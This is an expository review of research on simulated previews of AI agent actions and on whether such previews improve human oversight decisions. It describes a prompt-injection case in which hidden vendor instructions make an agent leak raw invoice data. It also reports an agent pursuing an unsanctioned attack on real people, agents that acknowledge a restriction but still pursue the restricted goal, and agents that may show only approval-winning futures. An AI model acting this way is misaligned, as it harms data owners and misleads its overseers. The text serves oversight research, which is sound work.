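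Engineers can look for the source of a forecast's error by replacing its simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) applies this method to forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after its release. The researchers took conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They were simulating a model's release rather than a command to an agent, but the same error analysis works for previews.

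A second simulation, run after the release, used conversations from the new model's own users. Any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as tools that behaved differently. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, but with perfect surroundings the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the surroundings and from the choice of conversations sometimes partly cancelled, so correcting only one can make a forecast worse.

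### How errors build up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, and that errors are independent and never corrected. The chance that a 50-step rollout is wholly right is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

For a whole rollout to be right 90% of the time, the model would need to be right 99.8% of the time at each step. Estimating the effect of a control input also requires two rollouts. At the model's current accuracy, both are entirely right only 13% of the time if their errors are independent.

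Real errors can do less damage than this. Many don't affect the decision, such as a misplaced pallet in an aisle nobody uses. Others correct themselves, as when a simulated robot reaches a barrier ten seconds early and waits there ten seconds longer. Errors also cluster, which leaves more rollouts free of them. If half of all rollouts never go wrong and the other half have a per-step accuracy of 96%, the average per-step accuracy is still 98%, but about 56% of rollouts are entirely correct.

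A mistake early in a preview can make the rest of it less accurate. As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains, each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction. One mistake can therefore put the simulation in a situation unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. The simulated agent also reacts to the mistake. If it turns at a junction that the real robot drives past, the simulated route soon has little in common with the real one. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that the share of correct states fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25 for one type of model, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for another.

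A model's accuracy over one step does not reliably predict its accuracy over many. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model. The two that were most accurate over one step produced worse plans than random actions when the goal was far away. Three versions are too few to establish why, but the result is a good reason to test a preview over the length of time it will cover in use. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), all twelve interactive world models got worse over longer periods, but the amount varied, with one losing 7% of its score and another losing 25%.

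One remedy is to predict in fewer, larger steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested two models on recorded robot movements. The one that took many small steps was more accurate up to one second ahead, while the one that predicted the whole interval in a single step was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

### How accurate are language models over many steps?

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models as world models that imitate text-based environments. They let seven agents attempt tasks inside the world models, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. These tests simulated the agents' own actions, not a person's input. The table shows the results for a world model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real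 environment from the start.

| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Success in reality | Success of replayed actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

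The world model predicted single steps less accurately in TextWorld than in WebShop, but its simulations were more reliable there. TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, so a prediction with different wording may count as wrong without misleading an agent. In WebShop, the model has to predict which products a search will return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A preview of a shopping instruction should therefore run the real search, because searching does no harm, and simulate only the purchase.

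The world model was also less reliable for weaker agents, whose actions differed more from those in its training data. With GPT-4o-mini in SciWorld, the ratio was 0.49 for a world model trained on a single agent's behaviour and 0.81 for one trained on a mixture. A control input often makes an agent do something unusual, so a world model trained only on undisturbed robots may be least accurate just after an operator intervenes.

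These ratios also hide errors on individual tasks. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks that an agent solved both in reality and with the replayed actions. An agent based on Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 WebShop tasks in reality and 24 by replay, for a ratio of 0.83, but it solved only 10 tasks both ways. An operator needs a correct forecast for one particular case, so this overlap is more relevant to previews than the ratio.

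Some simulators let an agent succeed at tasks it would fail in reality. In TextWorld, a very small agent solved 85 of 200 tasks in simulation and none in the real environment. Huang and colleagues cut these false successes to 19 by retraining the world model so that its predicted states made the agent's recorded next action about as likely as the real states did. They also showed why similarity to the real text is a poor training target. A standard similarity measure gave 0.97 to a shopping page that lacked only the product the agent needed, but 0.86 to a page that included this product and lacked irrelevant ones.

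Language models do much worse in environments they haven't trained on. The GlobeBench test asks a model to predict how an environment will respond to one action, given the full history. Of 20 models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6% of 1,632 items correct, and the runner-up managed 28.1%. On average, the models were right 43.5% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% of the time when it changed objects beyond those it named. This is worrying because side effects are among the most important things for a preview to show. However, Saban and colleagues drew most of the side-effect items from very long histories and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single wrong value. Each item covers only one step, so the test doesn't measure how errors build up.

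### When do predictions help an agent?

A prediction can be useful without being fully accurate, as the rough motion models in predictive displays were. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (May 2026), Xu, Huang and colleagues studied when this holds for agents that operate phones. An agent proposed three actions, a world model predicted the screen that would follow each, and a language model chose among them. Again, the simulated actions were the agent's own. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with two harnesses, M3A and MA3.5. MA3.5 makes the agent reason and check its work more.

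| Agent and harness | No prediction | Changes in words | Whole screen in words | Rendered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, M3A | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4, M3A | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, M3A | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, M3A | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MA3.5 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.1 |

Descriptions of the changes helped every agent in the simpler harness, but every kind of prediction hurt performance in the better one. When an agent already proposes the right action, an accurate prediction adds little, and a false one can lead the agent to reject that action. The world model predicted wrong screens especially when the outcome depended on an app's internal rules.

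Predictions also helped little when an agent was overconfident. It tends to propose nearly the same action three times, which leaves nothing to choose between, and it often keeps its original choice even when the prediction clearly shows a mistake. In a separate test on recorded tasks, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B predictions for every element on the screen before it chose. Its accuracy per step rose from 56.0% to 70.4%, but it used about 55 times as many tokens.

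Li and colleagues used predictions more sparingly, simulating a purchase in WebShop just before the agent made it. With up to two such checks per task, all seven agents improved by 1 to 16 percentage points. More checks often led to smaller gains.

### Can the copy tell that it is in a simulation?

A copied agent has the same policy as the original but acts on what it observes in the simulation. If no client ever answers its emails there, it may behave differently without intending to deceive. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because its actions have no consequences. However, work cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that awareness of a test often has little effect.

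An agent may also fail to recognise when its actions are real. During a cyber test, an agent pursued an unsanctioned attack on real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was at first uncertain whether the agent knew its targets were real, and published an analysis of the agent's behaviour in October 2026. Anthropic found four incidents in which its model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Someone should therefore test that the block on outside effects works before a dry run.

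Comparing the copy with the real agent can reveal common differences but not rare ones. If 300 matched cases show no difference, the copy could still behave differently in up to about 1% of cases, at 95% confidence. These could include the situations where an operator most needs a preview, such as an emergency stop. Engineers can reduce the risk by building the simulation from the agent's real files and messages, so that it contains fewer clues that it is a simulation.

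If we ask the agent what it would do instead of simulating it, its answer may be wrong, because a question about an instruction is a different input from the instruction itself and the policy may respond to the two differently. The agent also answers before it has seen what it will encounter on the way. For example, an assistant asked whom it would email about cancelled meetings may answer "the attendees", and later find that one attendee is a mailing list with 400 members. To foresee this, it would need a model of the manager's calendar as well as of itself.

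Training that rewards answers people like can widen the gap between what an agent says and what it does. Li, Feng and Sun found that an agent may acknowledge a restriction and still pursue the restricted goal. An agent's answer can help a person decide what to simulate, but it can't replace the simulation.

### Who chooses which futures to show?

A preview can also mislead even when every simulated future in it is accurate. Suppose an operator is considering three inputs that are worth 2, 5 and 9 points to the warehouse. The robot's software shows only the first two, because the third would slow the robot's deliveries. The operator compares them carefully and chooses the one worth 5, without knowing that the third was worth 4 points more. The software could also mislead the operator by showing one unlucky run with a closure beside one lucky run without a closure.

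An agent can give a misleading preview without scheming. If training rewards an agent whenever people approve its proposals, it may learn to show futures that win approval. An agent may also be careless. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a simulator often simulated only one future or overrode the simulation with their own reasoning.

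A separate program should therefore choose what to display, using a rule its developers fixed before seeing the results. For example, it could always show the baseline, the operator's own proposal, the average outcome and the worst 5% of runs. The operator should also be able to request options the agent didn't suggest. A fixed rule still leaves things out, but it can't be adjusted to favour the agent's preferred option once the results are in.

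### The inputs nobody applied

Suppose operators consider 1,000 inputs. The preview approves 700 and flags 300, and the operators apply only the approved ones. Of these, 665 work, so the preview was right about 95% of the inputs it approved. But this figure doesn't show whether the 300 flagged inputs would have failed.

| If this many rejected inputs would have failed | Share of all failures that the preview caught | Share of all successes that it wrongly flagged |
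|---|---|---|
| 270 | 89% | 4% |
| 15 | 30% | 30% |

The preview is excellent in the first case but no better than flagging 30% of inputs at random in the second. Operators have the same experience in both cases, and the records don't contain the two percentages needed for the waiting-time calculation. Williams and colleagues face the same limit, because they can check a forecast against reality only if OpenAI releases the model.

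The remedy is to apply a few rejected inputs anyway, chosen at random from those whose failure would be minor and reversible. Ten such trials would produce about nine failures in the first case and probably none or one in the second. Trials of dangerous inputs have to run at a test site or in a more detailed simulator instead of the real warehouse. Neither substitute is as good, and a second simulator may have the same errors as the first.

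A preview can also seem less accurate than it is when it is judged only on the inputs that were applied. Suppose an operator compares ten equally good inputs, using forecasts that are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest forecast will be about 6 points too high on average, so an input chosen for having the highest forecast will usually do worse than predicted.

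### How to test a preview

In a fair test, researchers record their predictions before they see the results. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, though they had updated their method after the model's release. When they combined these predictions with those for two earlier models, the predicted and actual rates agreed well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases.

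They also compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. For an operator's preview, the equivalent assumption is that the input will make no difference, and a preview that does no better than this isn't worth waiting for.

An operator who closes an aisle sees only what happens with it closed, not what would have happened with it open. A single case can therefore test the predicted outcome but not the predicted control effect. To test the effect, a developer needs a set of cases in which the input was applied or withheld at random, as in the customer-service trial by Sawarni and colleagues. The average difference in outcome between cases with and without the input should match the average predicted effect. The developer must not have used these cases to build or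 adjust the preview.

Developers should test a preview's probabilities for calibration. If a preview gives 200 inputs a 10% risk of a late order, about 20 orders should be late. Random variation could easily produce 16 or 24, but 32 would suggest that the preview understates the risk. Calibration isn't enough, because a preview that always shows the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between inputs. Developers should also check each type of input separately, since an overestimate for closures can hide an underestimate for emergency stops.

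A preview can mislead when the current case is unlike those it was tested on. If it has been accurate for 400 daytime closures but has never been tested on closing the loading bay at night, the screen should show "unknown" for a night closure instead of a confident number. One way to detect such cases is to train several environment models separately and compare their forecasts. If the forecasts differ widely, they are unreliable. But models that lack the same data can all make the same wrong forecast, so the program should also count how many tested cases resemble the current one.

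A preview that always displayed "unknown" would never be wrong, so test results should include how often it does this as well as how accurate its other forecasts are. A preview can also show a forecast for only part of a rollout. For example, if tests support the warehouse simulator's forecasts up to ten minutes ahead, the preview can show those ten minutes and mark the rest of the shift as unknown.

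## Do people make better control decisions with previews?

An accurate preview doesn't guarantee a good decision, because operators may misread it, ignore it or trust it when it is wrong. To find out whether previews help, researchers have to give them to some people, withhold them from others, and compare what the two groups decide. The comparison needs at least five measures:

- *Harmful inputs avoided.* This is the share of harmful inputs that people decide not to apply.
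- *Useful inputs still applied.* Somebody who refuses everything avoids all the harmful inputs, so the first figure means little without this one.
- *Time.* This is how long people take to decide.
- *Workload.* The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate such things as mental demand, effort and frustration.
- *Confidence matched to accuracy.* People state how likely they are to be right, and the Brier score averages the squared gap between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25.

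Feeling in control is different from making better control decisions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a programming agent, distinguishes how well people think they checked the agent's work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. A person can do well on the first two and still miss the defect.

Explanations can also help people without making them feel more in control. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, from Delft University of Technology, studied situations where a person's control takes effect after a delay. Explaining consequences and alternatives improved people's awareness of the situation, including what would happen next. It had no significant effect on how much in control they felt, so a questionnaire about control would not have detected the benefit.

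Few experiments vary the preview, and most that do involve machines that carry out commands directly, as in the TelePreview trial with five new users. For agents that make their own decisions, an approval study and a firefighting study varied what people saw about the consequences, but neither used a multi-step simulation to compute them. Studies of driving takeovers, activity logs and supervision provide only indirect evidence about previews, as do the studies of plan explanations and the reverse world model described earlier.

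### Can people predict the agent better?

Researchers who study explanations often test whether people can use them to predict a system's behaviour in new cases. They call this simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 people:

1. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer that GPT-4 gave.
2. They predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
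3. They made the prediction again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

The gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

| How the altered question differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It included extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| It changed a word such as "some" or "all" | 82% | 84% |
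| It reversed a premise | 36% | 40% |
| A language model wrote it freely | 53% | 53% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

The questions with a reversed premise are the most relevant to control inputs, since an input also changes the conditions under which an agent acts. On these questions, people did worse than a coin toss, with or without the explanation. Their comments suggest this was because the explanation often didn't cover the condition that had changed.

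Language models cost less than human participants but are a poor substitute for them. When language models made the predictions, Hong and Roth measured average gains of 15 to 32 points, but the models agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a language model therefore doesn't show that a preview would help an operator.

Tests with language models can still reveal flaws in an experiment's design. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted other models' answers to 1,204 questions about short passages. Seeing a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised its exact matches with that model's answers by 24.0 points, but also raised its matches with two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage, not about the Llama model. A preview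 could likewise teach an operator about the warehouse but little about the robot. To check, researchers could show some participants a preview computed with a different robot's policy.

The same kind of test could measure how well people predict an agent's response to a control input. Researchers would choose a set of situations and an input for each, such as closing aisle 4 at noon. They would apply each input to the real agent, or to a detailed simulator if a real trial would be dangerous, and record the response. One group of participants would then predict the response from only the situation and the input, while another group would also see a preview.

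If the preview covers the same input that participants are asked about, it shows them the answer. The test then measures whether they can read the preview and whether they notice when it is wrong, so researchers have to include some wrong previews. To test whether people have learned how the agent behaves, researchers need to preview one input and ask about another. For example, they could show participants how the robot responds to the closure of aisle 4, then ask what it would do if the loading bay closed too.

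The researchers would need about 350 independent predictions per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. In practice they would need more, because predictions from the same person tend to be similar. Even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't show that people make better decisions, since an operator may correctly predict that the robot will use the loading bay without knowing that people are working there.

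### Seeing the consequence before approving

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can discover the problem only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

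*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment with cases like this one. Eighty volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, with 20 people using each of four screens:

- The *ordinary prompt* briefly described the action.
- The *detailed prompt* added the exact inputs to the tool.
- The *log* added the user's original restriction and every recorded event in order of time.
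- The *consequence summary*, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting events and left the verdict to the reviewer.

Each person made 12 decisions, six about harmful requests and six about harmless ones, for 960 decisions in total. Comprehension is the share of questions about the request that people answered correctly.

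| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Consequence summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time in seconds | 16.3 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
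| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

Harmful approvals were about 31 points lower with the consequence summary than with the ordinary prompt. Giving people more facts accounted for roughly 22 of those points, since the log alone achieved that reduction. Connecting the facts appears to account for the other 8. After adjustment for task type, task length, trial order, and differences between people and scenarios, the estimated benefit of connecting the facts was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction in harmful approvals to a 3.8-point increase. Compared with the log, the summary may therefore have helped a great deal or done slight harm.

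The summary took about 5 seconds less than the log, with an interval that just excluded zero. It still took twice as long as the ordinary prompt and required much more effort. An extra 17 seconds is a short delay before sending an email but a long one before an emergency stop.

When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. This matters for previews of long rollouts, where a harmful outcome may depend on many simulated steps.

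To produce the summary, a program traces where a file's contents came from and works out the immediate effect of the pending action. It doesn't simulate later steps, such as what the agent will do if the reviewer approves the action, or whether it will try another route if the reviewer refuses. The experiment therefore supports showing people immediate consequences, but doesn't test whether a multi-step simulation would help them.

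Half of the requests were harmful, far more than most users would encounter. If only 5% were harmful and people's error rates stayed the same, the ordinary prompt would lead to 89% correct decisions and the summary to 85%, because the summary made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The summary leads to more correct decisions only when more than about 16% of requests are harmful. If approving a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold for preferring the summary drops to about 2%. But error rates would probably change, since people who rarely see a harmful request may stop reading carefully.

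Participants also saw only correct summaries. In a separate test without people, the program behind the summary detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as unknown. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it found 69 when its records were complete and 51 when they were incomplete. The researchers call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether reviewers catch them.

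The same program could also block requests without asking anyone. With this blocking, one agent carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. The tests with and without people used different cases, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a program should block the violations it can recognise and leave the doubtful cases to people, who can then spend longer on each.

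### Deciding whether to take over

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied 72 people who supervised robots in simulated burning buildings. The robot faced decisions such as whether to send firefighters in for an injured victim. It estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, kept the less sensitive ones and passed the rest to the person. The person could take over any decision the robot had kept or hand back any it had passed on.

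Everyone worked with two robots, one that passed on decisions above 3.5 and a more independent one that passed on only those above 5.0. Participants received one of three kinds of explanation:

- the robot's sensitivity estimate alone;
- the estimate with a chart of how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, contributed to it;
- the estimate with the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

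People who saw the consequences overruled the robot's division of labour more often than either other group, mostly by taking decisions themselves. The difference was greatest with the more independent robot and the more sensitive decisions. Overall, the association between explanation and behaviour was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

They also didn't significantly change the study's overall score for human control, but this score can miss improvements. It is the lowest of five measures, including people's understanding of the robot and their sense of responsibility, so an explanation that improves one measure can't raise the score if another is lower.

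The experiment shows that people intervene more often when they see consequences, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions. The share of victims rescued did not depend on the explanation, although most participants rescued everyone, which left little room for improvement. Verhagen and colleagues judged whether an intervention was appropriate by a sensitivity threshold of 4.2, derived from how comfortable people felt about leaving decisions to a machine.

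This study comes close to varying a preview, because the consequences were of options the person could choose. But the researchers wrote them in advance. A simulator would have based them on the current fire and given probabilities, and it would sometimes have been wrong.

Human-factors researchers have tested predictions as part of broader displays. The situation-awareness-based transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014, divides what an agent can show into three levels: what it is doing and intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that is. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people directing unmanned vehicles chose between two plans from an agent whose preferred plan was sometimes the worse one. They made better choices as the display added levels, without taking longer or having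 a higher workload. The highest level added projections and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The projections also covered only the agent's plans, not the operators' own commands.

The time available limits what any display can do. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked people in a driving simulator to respond to an automated car's suggestions, such as avoiding an obstacle or overtaking. The car also reported its accuracy. Two groups of 54 took part, one without a time limit and one with three different limits. The researchers had earlier asked 315 people to rate how much they would gain or lose from each outcome, and used these ratings to compare the drivers' choices with the best possible ones.

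| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible choices |
|---|---|
| No limit (average 3.5 seconds) | 15.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

When people had little time, they fell back on simple rules. They followed the car's suggestion more often when it concerned a possible collision, and otherwise chose the cautious option more often. Someone with so little time can't compare two simulated futures.

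Zhang and colleagues also tested warning beeps with eight people. Drivers achieved 79.0% of the best possible value when the beeps sounded only in situations where people tended to choose badly, 40.5% when they always sounded, and 29.0% without beeps. Drivers without beeps did much better in the earlier experiment, even with half a second to decide, which suggests that results from eight people are unstable. The beeps contained no forecast, so this isn't evidence for previews. It is another reason for any trial of previews to include a group that gets only an interruption.

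A forecast can also prompt people to step in earlier. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a person trains a driving agent by taking over when it is about to make a mistake. The display shows the agent's predicted path for the next second as a line of dots, which turn red if the path leads to a collision. This simulates the agent's own action, so the person sees what would happen without a takeover. They see the predicted effect of their own steering only after taking over, when blue dots show where it is leading, much like the on-line prediction in older predictive displays.

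After 10,000 steps of training, the agent completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best rival method. People controlled it for 29% of the training steps, compared with 32% to 69% for other methods that relied on human takeovers. But the agent also learned in a new way, treating each takeover as evidence about several predicted future positions, not just the current one. Cai and colleagues did not compare training with and without the dots, so the results can't show how much the dots contributed or whether they made supervision less tiring. Only five students took part.

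### When confidence rises more than accuracy

Several studies of supervision give reasons for caution. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using the Magentic-UI web agent. The studies tested records of the agent's past actions, not previews, but an operator has to check both in a similar way.

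In the first study, people used the agent's existing log and often missed small errors that changed the result. Ten of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In a pizza order, the log listed three items but the basket had only two, and the participant believed the log.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A preview that shows a series of sensible steps could reassure people for the same reason. Listing the requirements beside the simulated outcome might work better. For example, the preview could show that the order has to leave by noon and that the simulated robot delivers it at 12:10.

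The third study tested a new interface, based on these findings, that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but the rise in confidence is worrying because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it again.

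In the approval study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence summary than with the log. The studies' tasks and measures differed too much to say why the results differed. One possibility is that the summary stated the effect of a single action and linked it to evidence, while reviewers of a web agent had to judge a whole process.

Displays can also narrow what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people used websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden fees. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight, with the option of stopping it. The paper states that supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. People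 avoided being manipulated by the pre-ticked boxes in 80% of cases when supervising and 33% when working alone.

Part of this improvement came from participants stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, often without spotting the manipulation. The study had no matching set of harmless websites, so it can't show how much useful work this caution would prevent. Participants reported noticing manipulative designs slightly less often than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the alternatives on the same page.

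A preview could widen this view by showing what happens under other inputs, or narrow it further by showing only one future. Researchers can test this by placing a better option outside the preview and counting how many people find it. Noticing a problem may also not be enough to correct it. An operator who sees the robot heading for the loading bay, for example, still has to think of closing the bay. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

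Choosing can create a false sense of control. In a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked for several times as much money to sell it as people who had been handed one, although both had the same chance of winning. Langer called this the illusion of control. An operator who compares three simulated futures and picks one could likewise feel in control, even if the simulator predicts no better than guessing.

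People may also misjudge how much control they have over an agent. In the firefighting study, one robot passed 71% of decisions to the participants and the other passed 19%, yet only 53% of participants noticed any difference.

To measure the illusion, researchers could give one group real previews and another group equally convincing previews from unrelated situations. If both groups feel more in control but only the first makes better decisions, that feeling doesn't show whether a preview is useful. If neither group makes better decisions, the previews have only made people feel more in control. The experiment would have to use a simulated warehouse, since false previews could cause accidents in a real one.

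Harm might also appear only after long use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An operator who always has a preview may fall out of practice at predicting the robot and become less able to notice when the preview is wrong. The approval sessions lasted about 20 minutes and the firefighting sessions about an hour, too short to detect such a decline. Researchers could look for it by giving operators previews for several months, switching the previews off for a day, and comparing these operators' decisions with those of equally experienced operators who never had previews.
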